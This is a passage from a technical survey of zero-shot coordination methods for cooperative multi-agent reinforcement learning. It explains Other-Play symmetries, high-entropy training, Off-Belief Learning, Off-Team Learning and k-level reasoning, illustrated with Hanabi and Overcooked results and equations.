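The learned relabellings are approximate. Muglich and colleagues applied them to six agents that were not used in the search and averaged about 24 points. One relabelling lowered the average to 23.32, and three in a row lowered it to 20.94.

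### Cross-play gains by environment

The simplest test was a two-round lever game with three equal levers. Five designers' programs each recovered exactly the six ways of reordering the levers. Other-Play then leads to a sensible plan: choose at random, repeat after a match, and after a mismatch move to the one lever that neither player pulled. In the game with immediate and delayed rewards, the search also found the swap, but only after the experimenters added a small bias against leaving the actions unchanged. Swapping the actions and leaving them unchanged both preserve the score, so the objective alone does not favour either.

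The two larger tests compared populations of five agents. The Overcooked V2 test used one kitchen.

| Game | Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2 | PPO | 162.33 | 6.74 |
| Overcooked V2 | PPO with expected return symmetries | 27.81 | 15.8 |
| Hanabi | PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Hanabi | PPO with Other-Play, 120 colour orders | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Hanabi | PPO with expected return symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

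The Hanabi result is strong, because eleven learned relabellings raised cross-play far more than the full list of colour symmetries did, with almost no loss in self-play. The Overcooked V2 result is much weaker. Cross-play more than doubled, but self-play fell by 83%, so the gap between them closed mainly because the agents became worse at the game.

Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that the search's success depends heavily on the policies it starts from. The search is also sensitive to how the rewriting network is initialised, so they start with a network that changes nothing. It also takes a lot of computation. Each relabelling in the second round of the Hanabi search took 2.25 billion game steps, so 64 of them took 144 billion for each designer. Like Other-Play, the method cannot break the tie between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-round game with two levers.

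### High-entropy training

The second method relies on the entropy bonus, an incentive to act randomly that PPO already includes. The entropy of a policy after history $\tau$ is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\pi(\cdot\mid\tau))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tau)\log\pi(a\mid\tau).$$

It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. With the bonus, training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

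$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{Ent}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau_t))\right].$$

The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Training stops changing the policy when the two terms cancel. At that point, the policy follows the same exponential rule as the reference policies above, with $\alpha$ as the temperature.

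A game with two actions shows why the strength matters. Two players score 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If each chooses the first action with probability $x$, that action earns $x$ on average and the other earns $1-x$. Training can therefore come to rest only where

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x-1)/\alpha}}.$$

One solution is always $x=1/2$. When $\alpha$ is below 1/2, there are two more, and training moves towards one of them. At $\alpha=0.25$, these two are about 0.98 and 0.02, so two agents match about 96% of the time if their runs ended at the same solution and about 4% of the time if their runs ended at opposite ones. When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, only $x=1/2$ remains, so every run ends there and all pairs match half the time.

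These agents are compatible, but they are only guessing, because the game has no safer option. In the three-action game used earlier to explain Other-Play, the safer option is action 3, which earns a certain 1 point and is the best reply if the partner chooses actions 1 and 2 equally often. Forkel and colleagues found that separate runs became compatible once the coefficient passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

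Agents that act so randomly score poorly, so Forkel and colleagues remove the randomness after training by having each agent always take its most probable action. This works because the exponential rule ranks actions by expected return, so even a very random policy can still rank them correctly, and the final agent uses only the ranking. However, the ranking is based on a partner who acts randomly, which causes problems in some games.

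### The theorem and its conditions

Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite Dec-POMDP has a threshold $\alpha'$ above which training has exactly one resting point, which it reaches from any starting policy. The resulting policy is equivariant under all the game's symmetries. Separate runs therefore produce the same policy, so cross-play scores equal self-play scores.

The proof starts with a bonus so large that the reward hardly matters. The only resting point is then the policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. Making the bonus slightly smaller moves this point a little but creates no new ones. Relabelling a resting point by a symmetry of the game also gives a resting point. Since there is only one, the relabelled policy must be the same as the original, which makes the policy equivariant.

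The theorem requires the policy to have a separate adjustable number for each action after each possible history, and training to follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to ordinary training, which uses finite steps and noisy gradient estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present the extension as a conjecture. Hanabi agents meet neither of the theorem's conditions, because they use neural networks and learn from sampled games.

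The form of the bonus also matters. The training rule above rewards randomness in the current situation. A common alternative, the maximum-entropy objective, also rewards an agent for steering the game towards situations where it will have more choices. Forkel and colleagues modify the three-action game so that matching on action 1 or action 2 leads to an extra round with ten meaningless choices. With the maximum-entropy objective, a larger bonus makes the agents more likely to settle on one of those two actions, and separate runs can still disagree on which one.

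### Hanabi scores and training cost

The Hanabi experiments used PPO with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier turns. The usual coefficient was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Self-play, usual bonus | Cross-play, usual bonus | Self-play, high bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
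| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Chirra and colleagues retested the two-player agents in November 2026 and obtained nearly the same cross-play scores, 24.43 with the high bonus and 15.63 with the usual one. They used the agents that Forkel and colleagues had trained, so they confirmed the scores but did not repeat the training.

The high-bonus score is more reliable than the size of the improvement. An appendix to the paper by Forkel and colleagues reports four more runs with the usual bonus and the same main settings, which averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. The two sets of high-bonus runs differ by only 0.03.

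The previous best two-player cross-play score was 24.30, from a method based on Off-Belief Learning, so the new record is only slightly higher, but the saving in computation is larger. On an L40S graphics processor, one high-entropy run took more than 40 hours for two players and more than 60 for three. One run of Off-Belief Learning, with its several levels, took more than 240 hours for either number of players.

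This comparison leaves out the search for a good coefficient. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but gives no practical way to calculate it, so designers have to train groups of agents at increasing coefficients until cross-play matches self-play. Forkel and colleagues trained four agents at each of ten coefficients for two-player Hanabi, which comes to more than 1,600 hours for this network.

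How much PPO agents learn from their own estimates of how well a game will go also matters, because errors in these estimates can favour one of several equivalent conventions. With the coefficient fixed at 0.05, heavier reliance on the estimates cut cross-play from 24.48 to 7.94, while self-play stayed above 24. With no reliance on them, both scores fell to 14.96. Networks without memory needed a much higher coefficient than recurrent ones. Agents trained with different coefficients still played almost perfectly together if both values were high and close to each other.

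In the original Overcooked, where earlier researchers had used coefficients of at most 0.1, cross-play in some kitchens was still improving at 0.50.

### Games where a strong bonus gives a poor policy

Forkel and colleagues also describe games in which no coefficient works. In one, the first player sees a cat or a dog and the second player tries to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to reveal the animal, or end the game and take 1 point. The second player can also decline to guess and take 1 point.

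Self-play agents signal with the light and earn 10, but agents from separate runs may give "on" opposite meanings and lose 10 when paired. The best equivariant policy is to reveal the animal, which earns 7. High-entropy training finds this policy at entropy coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5. If revealing the animal deducts 8 points, it is still the best equivariant choice and earns 2, but it is worthwhile only if the second player almost always guesses correctly. A partner trained with a strong entropy bonus makes too many mistakes, so the first player learns to end the game for 1 point. With a weaker bonus, the agents go back to private light signals.

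In another example, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 3 if both choose the first or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. Strangers should choose the third action and earn 2. High-entropy agents instead pick at random between the first two and average 1.5, because those actions earn more with a partner who chooses all three about equally often.

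By the same reasoning, high-entropy training above the threshold fails in the original lever game. With a partner who pulls all ten levers about equally often, a 1.0 lever earns about 0.10 and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. The final agents choose among the nine equal levers and match 1/9 of the time, so they earn about 0.11 on average, whereas Other-Play earns 0.9. High-entropy training stops agents from breaking a symmetry arbitrarily, but it does not lead them to the option that the symmetry leaves unique. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found that raising the entropy bonus in Yōkai destroyed coordination before cross-play became high.

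### Why equivariant agents may not follow human conventions

Equivariance does not determine what a hint means. Every colour hint could mean "play your newest card", or every one could mean "play your oldest card". People who play together may have settled on either meaning through teaching or habit, and an agent cannot infer which one they chose from the rules of Hanabi or its symmetries.

Both methods leave this choice to training. Muglich and colleagues found that their best Hanabi agent often used a rank hint to mean "play your fifth card", and did so more consistently than the best Other-Play agent. This consistency helps partners trained in the same way, but not a person who reads the hint literally. High-entropy training goes further and can make every run settle on the same convention, which raises cross-play scores whether or not people use that convention. Chirra and colleagues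 found that high-entropy agents scored less than half as much with bots trained on human games as with each other. The researchers later added human conventions by combining high-entropy training with a policy written by a language model.

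## Off-Belief Learning: controlling how agents interpret each other's past actions

A Hanabi hint can carry a private message only if the receiver reads one into it, and Off-Belief Learning controls how the receiver interprets the hint. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced the method in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). An agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, whatever policy the partner really follows. It assumes that both players will follow $\pi_1$, the policy it is learning, for the rest of the game.

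If $\pi_0$ acts at random, it might name red whether or not the red card is playable, so the receiver learns from a red hint only which cards are red. The agent can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of that information.

### The counterfactual value and the update rule

The method needs two kinds of history. Let $\tau$ be the full history of the game, including cards that some players cannot see, and let $\tau^i$ be the part that player $i$ has seen and done. Many full histories can fit the same $\tau^i$. How likely each one is depends on how the players have been choosing their actions. The belief

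$$\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)=P(\tau\mid\tau^i,\pi_0)$$

is the probability that $\tau$ is the true history, given player $i$'s view, if everyone had followed $\pi_0$. The counterfactual value of player $i$'s position is then

$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(\tau^i)=\sum_{\tau}V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\,\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i),$$

where $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected reward from $\tau$ onwards if all players follow $\pi_1$. The value of taking action $a$ at step $t$ is

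$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau_t\sim\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\cdot\mid\tau^i_t),\;\tau_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{T}(\cdot\mid\tau_t,a)}\left[R(s_t,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state in $\tau_t$, $R(s_t,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next full history. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

$$\pi_1(a\mid\tau^i)=\frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a'\mid\tau^i)/\alpha\right)}.$$

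The sum runs over all available actions $a'$, and $\alpha$ is the same kind of temperature as in high-entropy training. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the agent almost always takes the best action.

### The cat-and-dog game

The cat-and-dog game described earlier is a variant of one that Hu and colleagues used to test this rule. In their version, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can leave a light off, switch it on, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game and take 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess which animal it is, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and take 0.5.

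The calculation starts with Bob, who moves last. If Alice has removed the barrier, he sees the pet and earns 10. If he sees only the light, he treats it as the choice of a random player, so a cat and a dog remain equally likely. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice knows Bob will act this way, so she can work out the value of each of her actions. The table also shows her values if she expects Bob to pick one of his three options at random.

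| Alice's action | Value if Bob acts at random | Value under Off-Belief Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Use the light, on or off | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | −4.83 | 5 |

Under Off-Belief Learning, Alice removes the barrier, and the pair earns 5 points even if she and Bob come from different training runs. If she instead expects Bob to act randomly, she ends the game for 1 point, because he would ignore the pet even if she gave up points to show it to him. This best response to random play is the first step of a cognitive hierarchy, a model in which each level plays the best response to the levels below it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, higher levels never learned to remove the barrier and went straight to using arbitrary light signals.

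Self-play agents use the light as a private code, as in the other version of the game. In pairings across ten independent runs, about half earned 10 and the rest lost 10.

Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022), written by three of the developers, uses an example to show how a private code disappears during training. Alice sees a red or blue card, and both players win \$5 if Bob names the colour. She can send him a free "1" or "2", or pay \$1 to show him the card. If she starts by sending "1" for blue, Bob still treats the number as random, so he guesses correctly only half the time and the pair averages \$2.50. Showing the card earns \$4, so Alice eventually learns to do that instead.

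### Why separate runs should reach the same policy

Hu and colleagues prove that for any starting policy $\pi_0$ and any temperature above zero, there is exactly one $\pi_1$. Their proof works backwards through the game, as in the example. At a player's last possible decision, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and the belief under $\pi_0$, which are both fixed. The update rule turns these values into one set of probabilities. This fixes the values at the decisions just before it, and so on back to the first move. Ties don't create more than one solution, because a temperature above zero gives equally good actions equal probabilities.

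Self-play has no such starting point, because how Bob interprets the light and when Alice switches it on depend on each other. Any consistent combination of the two is a possible convention. Off-Belief Learning removes this circularity by fixing the meaning of Alice's action in advance.

Designers who start from the same $\pi_0$ and use the same temperature get the same policy, so their agents score as well together as copies of one agent would. The designers don't need a list of symmetries. In theory, the random numbers used in training don't affect the policy.

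A second theorem concerns the quality of the new policy:

$$J(\pi_1)\ge J(\pi_0)-\frac{T\alpha}{e},$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of steps in a game and $e\approx2.718$. At a low temperature, the new policy is therefore at worst slightly worse than the old one. However, it may not be the best reply to itself. The partner really follows $\pi_1$, so an agent that interpreted its actions correctly could sometimes do better. This problem nearly disappears if designers apply the rule repeatedly until the policy stops changing. At that point the agents' beliefs about the past are correct, and no player can gain more than $T\alpha/e$ by switching policy alone, at any stage of the game.

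### Random play and grounded information

The choice of a random starting policy has a simple justification in probability theory. By Bayes' rule, player $i$'s belief after a series of observations $o^i_t$ and actions $a_t$ is

$$P(\tau\mid\tau^i,\pi_0)=\frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t\mid\tau)\,\pi_0(a_t\mid\tau_t)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\prod_t P(o^i_t\mid\tau')\,\pi_0(a_t\mid\tau'_t)}.$$

The factor $P(\tau)$ covers chance events such as the shuffle, and $P(o^i_t\mid\tau)$ is the probability of the observation if $\tau$ is the true history. If $\pi_0$ ignores private information, it takes action $a_t$ with the same probability in every history that the player considers possible. The terms containing $\pi_0$ then cancel and leave the grounded belief:

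$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau\mid\tau^i)=\frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t\mid\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\prod_t P(o^i_t\mid\tau')}.$$

As the temperature approaches zero, $\pi_1$ becomes an optimal grounded policy, the best the players can do if neither infers anything from the other's choices. Any $\pi_0$ that ignores private information gives the same result. Hu and colleagues used uniformly random play because it produces varied games for training.

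Off-Belief Learning then reintroduces conventions gradually. The grounded policy is level 1. Applying the same rule with level 1 as the new $\pi_0$ produces level 2, applying it to level 2 produces level 3, and so on. A level 2 agent that sees its partner pass up an apparently good move infers that the partner has information suggesting the move is bad. Hanabi conventions develop from level 1's habits in the same way. When a level 1 agent is trying to get its partner to play a card, it first names either the colour or the rank, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card it knows is playable. The order therefore carries information, which level 2 learns to use.

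### Belief models and imagined transitions

Hanabi has too many possible histories for a computer to list, so the practical version of Off-Belief Learning estimates beliefs with a neural network. Each level takes two rounds of training.

1. **Train a belief model.** Agents play many games with the previous level's policy, or at random for level 1. A recurrent network sees each game from one player's side and learns to predict that player's hand, card by card from oldest to newest. The program knows the true hand, so it can correct every prediction.
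2. **Train the policy.** Two copies of the new policy play real games. At each turn, the belief model proposes a hand that the acting player might hold if the previous level had played the game so far. The program sets up a fictitious game with that hand, applies the player's chosen action, and lets the partner reply with the new policy. What happens in the fictitious game tells the policy how good the action was.

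In a two-player game, the learning target for an action at step $t$ is

$$G'_t=r'_t+r'_{t+1}+\max_a Q(a\mid\tau'_{t+2}),$$

where $r'_t$ and $r'_{t+1}$ are the rewards for the player's action and the partner's reply, and the last term is the network's estimate of what the player can still earn from its next turn. Training moves the network's value for the chosen action towards this target. The real game meanwhile continues with the real cards, so the policy practises in positions that competent players reach.

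Hu and colleagues considered a simpler scheme in which $\pi_0$ plays the first part of each game and $\pi_1$ takes over. This needs no belief model, but random players rarely reach the positions that good players face. Giving an ordinary self-play agent the grounded belief as an extra input would not prevent private conventions, because the real game would still reward them.

### The 2021 results in Hanabi

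Hu and colleagues trained every level with five seeds and played 5,000 games per pairing. A pair that lost all its lives scored zero. They also tested the agents with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that uses rank hints to mark playable cards, and Color Bot uses colour hints in the same way. Clone Bot is a proxy for human players, trained to imitate them from 240,954 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena.

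| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows how far players can get in Hanabi without conventions, scoring almost 21 points out of 25. For more than 60% of the cards it played, the player knew both the colour and rank. For about another 28%, it knew only the rank, and an inspection found that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour. Late in the game, when hints had run low, it sometimes risked a spare life by playing a card it knew nothing about.

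Most of the gain from conventions came at level 2, and level 4 added only 0.08 points to cross-play. Scores with Color Bot kept rising at deeper levels, but scores with Rank Bot fell after level 2, so the conventions that develop from literal play seem to suit some partners better than others. Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot does not show flexibility, because Rank Bot came from the same five Other-Play runs.

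When paired with Clone Bot, all four levels scored much higher than Other-Play did. But even level 4 scored more than 4 points below the 21.01 that Clone Bot reached with a copy of itself. The paper reports no games with people. Meta AI says that many Hanabi players found these agents more intuitive than earlier ones, but gives no figures.

Off-Belief Learning's advantage over Other-Play in cross-play was larger with three players. When all three agents came from different runs, levels 1 to 4 scored 20.41, 22.50, 22.85 and 23.02, while Other-Play scored 17.36. In mixed teams with Clone Bot, level 2 scored highest at 14.09, with levels 3 and 4 slightly lower, while Other-Play scored 12.18.

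### What the method needs and where it fails

Off-Belief Learning needs simulator access at every training step, because each target comes from a game that the program has set to an imagined state. It also needs a lot of hardware. Hu and colleagues ran 6,400 games in parallel on 40 CPU cores, with two GPUs choosing the agents' moves, a third updating the network, and one or two more running the belief model. Four levels require four belief models and four policies, and each depends on the one before. Starting each network from the previous level's weights saves some time. The only training time Hu and colleagues report is 40 hours, for self-play agents on the same system. The run of more than 240 hours that Forkel and colleagues timed is a better guide to how long the whole method takes.

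The uniqueness theorem assumes exact calculation, but real training is noisy. In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely occur. The level 1 policy almost always removes the barrier, so level 2 has few examples from which to learn what the light means, and a small chance imbalance between cats and dogs can look like a signal. Each further level can amplify that imbalance. They suggest using a higher temperature or stronger regularisation.

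Differences between two designers' programs might have a similar effect. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested this in Yōkai with several implementations of Other-Play that differed in code-level details, and found that agents from different implementations cooperated about as well as agents from the same one. It tested no other method or game, so the question remains open for Off-Belief Learning.

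Uniqueness also requires the players to take turns. If two players move only once, at the same time, and must choose the same one of two actions, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play. Hu and colleagues avoid this by ordering the moves and hiding the first until both players have acted. The second player then assumes that the first followed $\pi_0$. This restores uniqueness, but the order can change the resulting policy, so the designers would have to agree on the order.

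A unique policy can also be a poor one. Suppose the designers treat the original lever game in this way, with random play as $\pi_0$ and a very low temperature. The second player expects a random pull, so it picks one of the nine equal levers at random, as a high-entropy agent does. The first player foresees this and does the same, so they match only one time in nine.

Finally, Off-Belief Learning agents don't adapt to a partner during a game. They interpret the partner's last hint by the same rule as the first, whereas people notice each other's habits and can establish a convention after a few turns.

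### Off-Team Learning: belief models on unfamiliar play

The belief model learns from games played by one level's policy, but the next level's training uses it on games played by the new policy. This mismatch is worst at level 1, where the belief model has learned from random players. Random players lose their lives quickly and score close to zero, whereas a trained level 1 agent plays long games and scores about 20. In these unfamiliar games, the belief model may propose hands that contradict the hints already given.

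Training the model on the new policy's games would not solve this, because the model would then learn what the new policy's actions mean instead of what $\pi_0$'s mean. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives an approximate solution. Half of the training games are unchanged. In the other half, the new policy plays the real game, and at each step the program does the following.

1. It samples a possible hand from the current belief model and sets up a fictitious game with it.
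2. It lets the old policy make the next move in that fictitious game.
3. It trains the belief model on the resulting history and hand.

The model therefore learns each step from its own estimate of the step before, starting from the deal, where the rules alone determine the probabilities. The new policy generates most of each history, but the old policy still determines how actions relate to hidden cards.

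Cui and colleagues tested this in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives. In one setting, they also removed the check that normally rejects impossible hands. The ordinary belief model then produced a valid hand at only about 83% of steps during level 1 training, compared with more than 99.5% for the new model. The new model raised the level 1 cross-play score from 16.71 to 21.15 without the check, but only from 20.17 to 21.05 with it, so the problem lowers scores less in normal use.

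Their second change trains the policy itself with other partners. Off-Belief Learning can use games in which a different policy plays one seat, because the training targets come from imagined pasts and do not depend on how that policy actually plays. Cui and colleagues paired each level with the levels just below and above it, and exposed the belief models to the same variety of partners. In standard Hanabi, this stopped the decline at higher levels.

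| Level | Cross-play, Off-Belief Learning | Cross-play, with both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 | 21.61 |
| 2 | 23.75 | 23.78 |
| 3 | 24.10 | 24.22 |
| 4 | 24.03 | 24.29 |
| 5 | 23.99 | 24.30 |

The 24.30 is the record that high-entropy training later beat.

The gains with unfamiliar partners were small. Using 3,200 recorded games from Clone Bot in training raised the agent's score with Clone Bot from 16.19 to 16.64, and using 3,200 from Rank Bot raised its score with Rank Bot from 14.47 to 15.66, a difference about the size of the statistical error. Because the agent had trained on its partner's games, these tests measure ad hoc teamwork rather than zero-shot coordination. Cui and colleagues describe both techniques as heuristics that do not converge to the exact solution.

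### Measuring conventions in people and agents

Cross-play scores show that agents have incompatible conventions, but not what those conventions are. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a more direct measure for Hanabi. Whenever a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. For $N$ plays, the convention gap is

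$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\hat p_k-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}y_k,$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the calculated probability of failure for play $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose the hints and the visible cards leave eight possible copies for a card, and three of them would fit on the stacks. The literal probability of failure is 5/8. If players in such positions fail much less often than that, they have probably learned something from their partner's choice of hints.

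Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention, because the gap is also positive when the partner just prefers to hint playable cards.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (October 2026), Fukushima and Puphal used this measure to compare people with Off-Belief Learning agents. The agents were the published models, including a fifth level that the 2021 paper does not report. The human data were 9,017 plays from 425 games on hanab.live.

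| Players | Literal probability of failure | Actual failures | Convention gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

Level 1's gap is small, but the theory does not guarantee that it is zero. A level 1 agent reads hints almost literally, yet it may still prefer to hint playable cards, which gives its hints meaning beyond their literal content. Even a partner who hints at random produces a slight gap, because a hint must match at least one card, so the available hints depend on the hand. Higher levels play cards that look riskier on the literal evidence, yet they fail less often than level 1. About 75% of level 5's gap comes from its habit of playing a card immediately after a colour hint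 points to it. On the literal evidence, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked the immediate response, the agents often played the card one turn later, and their score fell by 2.03 points. Forbidding them to play any card known only by its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points.

The same study shows that designers must agree on a level as well as on a method. A level 1 agent scored 21.09 with a copy of itself but only 19.33 with a level 5 partner. The level 5 agent treated colour hints as instructions to play, and 13.3% of those plays failed because the level 1 agent was not using the hints that way. Pairs from levels 2 to 5 coordinated much better.

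People have a larger gap than any level, even though human pairs averaged 18.52 points and level 5 averaged 24.16. In situations where people and agents both rely on conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The main difference is a convention that Hanabi players call a finesse, in which a player hints about one card to tell their partner to play another. When people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about a different card, the literal probability of failure was 69.6%, but they failed only 5.7% of the time. Level 5 rarely made such plays and gained little from them.

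Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express this kind of hint, since a hint about one card can mean only what the level below used it to mean. Training five levels does not rule out that a deeper one would find the finesse. The human players did not have to discover it themselves, because the hanab.live community publishes and teaches a system of conventions that includes it. Casual players might play more like the agents.

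The finding also affects how to interpret tests with human proxy bots. Fukushima and Puphal trained an imitator on 1,700 human games, and it learned the common response to colour hints but not the finesse. Where people had a gap of 61.3 points, the imitator had a gap of −5.7. Clone Bot learned from about 140 times as many games, so it may have kept more of the rare conventions, but a good score with Clone Bot does not show that an agent can follow those conventions.

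## Synchronous k-level reasoning: training every depth of reasoning at once

The levels in Off-Belief Learning adapt an older idea from behavioural game theory, which studies how people play games in practice. Costa-Gomes and Crawford pointed out in 2006 that people facing an unfamiliar game often do not play its equilibrium, the combination of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. In one example, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins. A player who expects random numbers, averaging 50, names 25, one who expects the others to name 25 names 12.5, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. Few people reason that far. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games.

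Two models describe these steps, and in both of them level 0 acts at random. In k-level reasoning, each level plays the best response to the level directly below:

$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi,\pi_{k-1}).$$

In a cognitive hierarchy, each level plays the best response to a mixture of all the levels below:

$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}w_j\,J(\pi,\pi_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the share of partners that the player expects to find at level $j$.

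Both models suit zero-shot coordination in principle, for the same reasons that Off-Belief Learning does. Because level 0 acts at random, level 1 has only grounded information to use. If every best response were unique, designers who started from the same level 0 would also get the same hierarchy.

The drawback, as in the cat-and-dog game, is that level 1 is trained to play with a partner that keeps acting at random. Hu and colleagues note that in a turn-based game with no hidden information, Off-Belief Learning finds the best policy at level 1, while a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves.

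### The failed attempts of 2020

In their work on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues had tried both k-level reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy in two-player Hanabi, training one level at a time with three seeds each. The best cross-play score in five levels of the cognitive hierarchy was 2.48. Over ten levels of k-level reasoning, the cross-play score peaked at 6.87 at level 9, then fell to 2.05 at level 10. From level 3 onwards, the odd levels scored between 2.99 and 6.87, while the even levels scored at most 2.08.

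The attempts were also slow. Training five levels of the cognitive hierarchy took several days because each new agent had to learn to cooperate with a set of primitive partners. On the same hardware, an Other-Play agent reached 23 points in self-play in under 20 hours.

Hu and colleagues found the failure unsurprising in hindsight, since neither model can solve the lever game. Level 1 trains with a random partner, so it settles by chance on one of the nine levers worth 1.0, and level 2 copies that choice. Level 2 then scores 1.0 with the level 1 player it trained with, but only 1/9 on average with a level 1 player from another run.

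### Training all levels in parallel

In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) returned to k-level reasoning with two changes. The first was to train all the levels at the same time. Each level has its own machine, and a central server stores the latest version of every policy.

1. The server starts with random network weights for levels 1 to 5. Level 0 chooses uniformly among the legal moves and never changes.
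2. Each machine downloads its own level and the level below, and trains its own level towards a best response.
3. After every 50 updates, the machine uploads its new weights and downloads the current version of its partner.
4. All the machines stop after 24 hours.

Sequential training runs each level for 24 hours in turn, so five levels take five days. Parallel training takes one day but uses five machines, so it shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

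The second change added another learner, which trains alongside the hierarchy as a best response to all of its levels. Level $j$ supplies about $e^{-1}/(5-j)!$ of this learner's partners, so levels 5 and 4 each supply about 37%, level 3 supplies 18%, level 2 supplies 6%, and the two lowest levels supply very little. After training, this learner is the agent that plays with unfamiliar partners. Its network has a memory, so it can infer what kind of partner it has during a game and adjust. Cui and colleagues call the whole method synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response, or SyKLRBR.

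### Why a moving partner discourages private conventions

An agent that trains for a day with one fixed partner can learn that partner's quirks. If the partner hints blue before discarding, the agent can come to rely on that habit, and the agent at the next level can build on it. In parallel training, the partner may have dropped the habit by the time the agent next downloads a copy of its policy.

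Cui and colleagues explain the effect through entropy. A new network gives all actions similar values, so at first every level acts almost at random. The policies become more predictable as training goes on. Over the whole run, an agent therefore meets many versions of its partner, and a mixture of policies is at least as random as its members are on average:

$$\mathrm{Ent}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi^{(m)}\right)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Ent}\left(\pi^{(m)}\right),$$

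where $\pi^{(1)},\dots,\pi^{(M)}$ are the versions. Suppose one version always discards its oldest card in some position and a later version always discards its newest. Each is perfectly predictable, but an even mixture of them is not.

This randomness exposes the learner to a wider range of positions, so an unfamiliar partner is less likely to lead it into one it has never seen. It also makes the partner's actions less informative about hidden cards, so the learner has to rely more on grounded information. Off-Belief Learning produces this second effect by design, whereas here it is a by-product of training.

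To check the second effect, Cui and colleagues trained one network to infer hidden cards from the play of a finished level 1 agent, and another from the play of ten versions of that agent saved during training. The prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 1.58 for the finished agent and 1.70 for the saved versions. The difference is in the predicted direction and well above the statistical error of 0.01, but the test covers only the lowest trained level.

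### Results in two-player Hanabi

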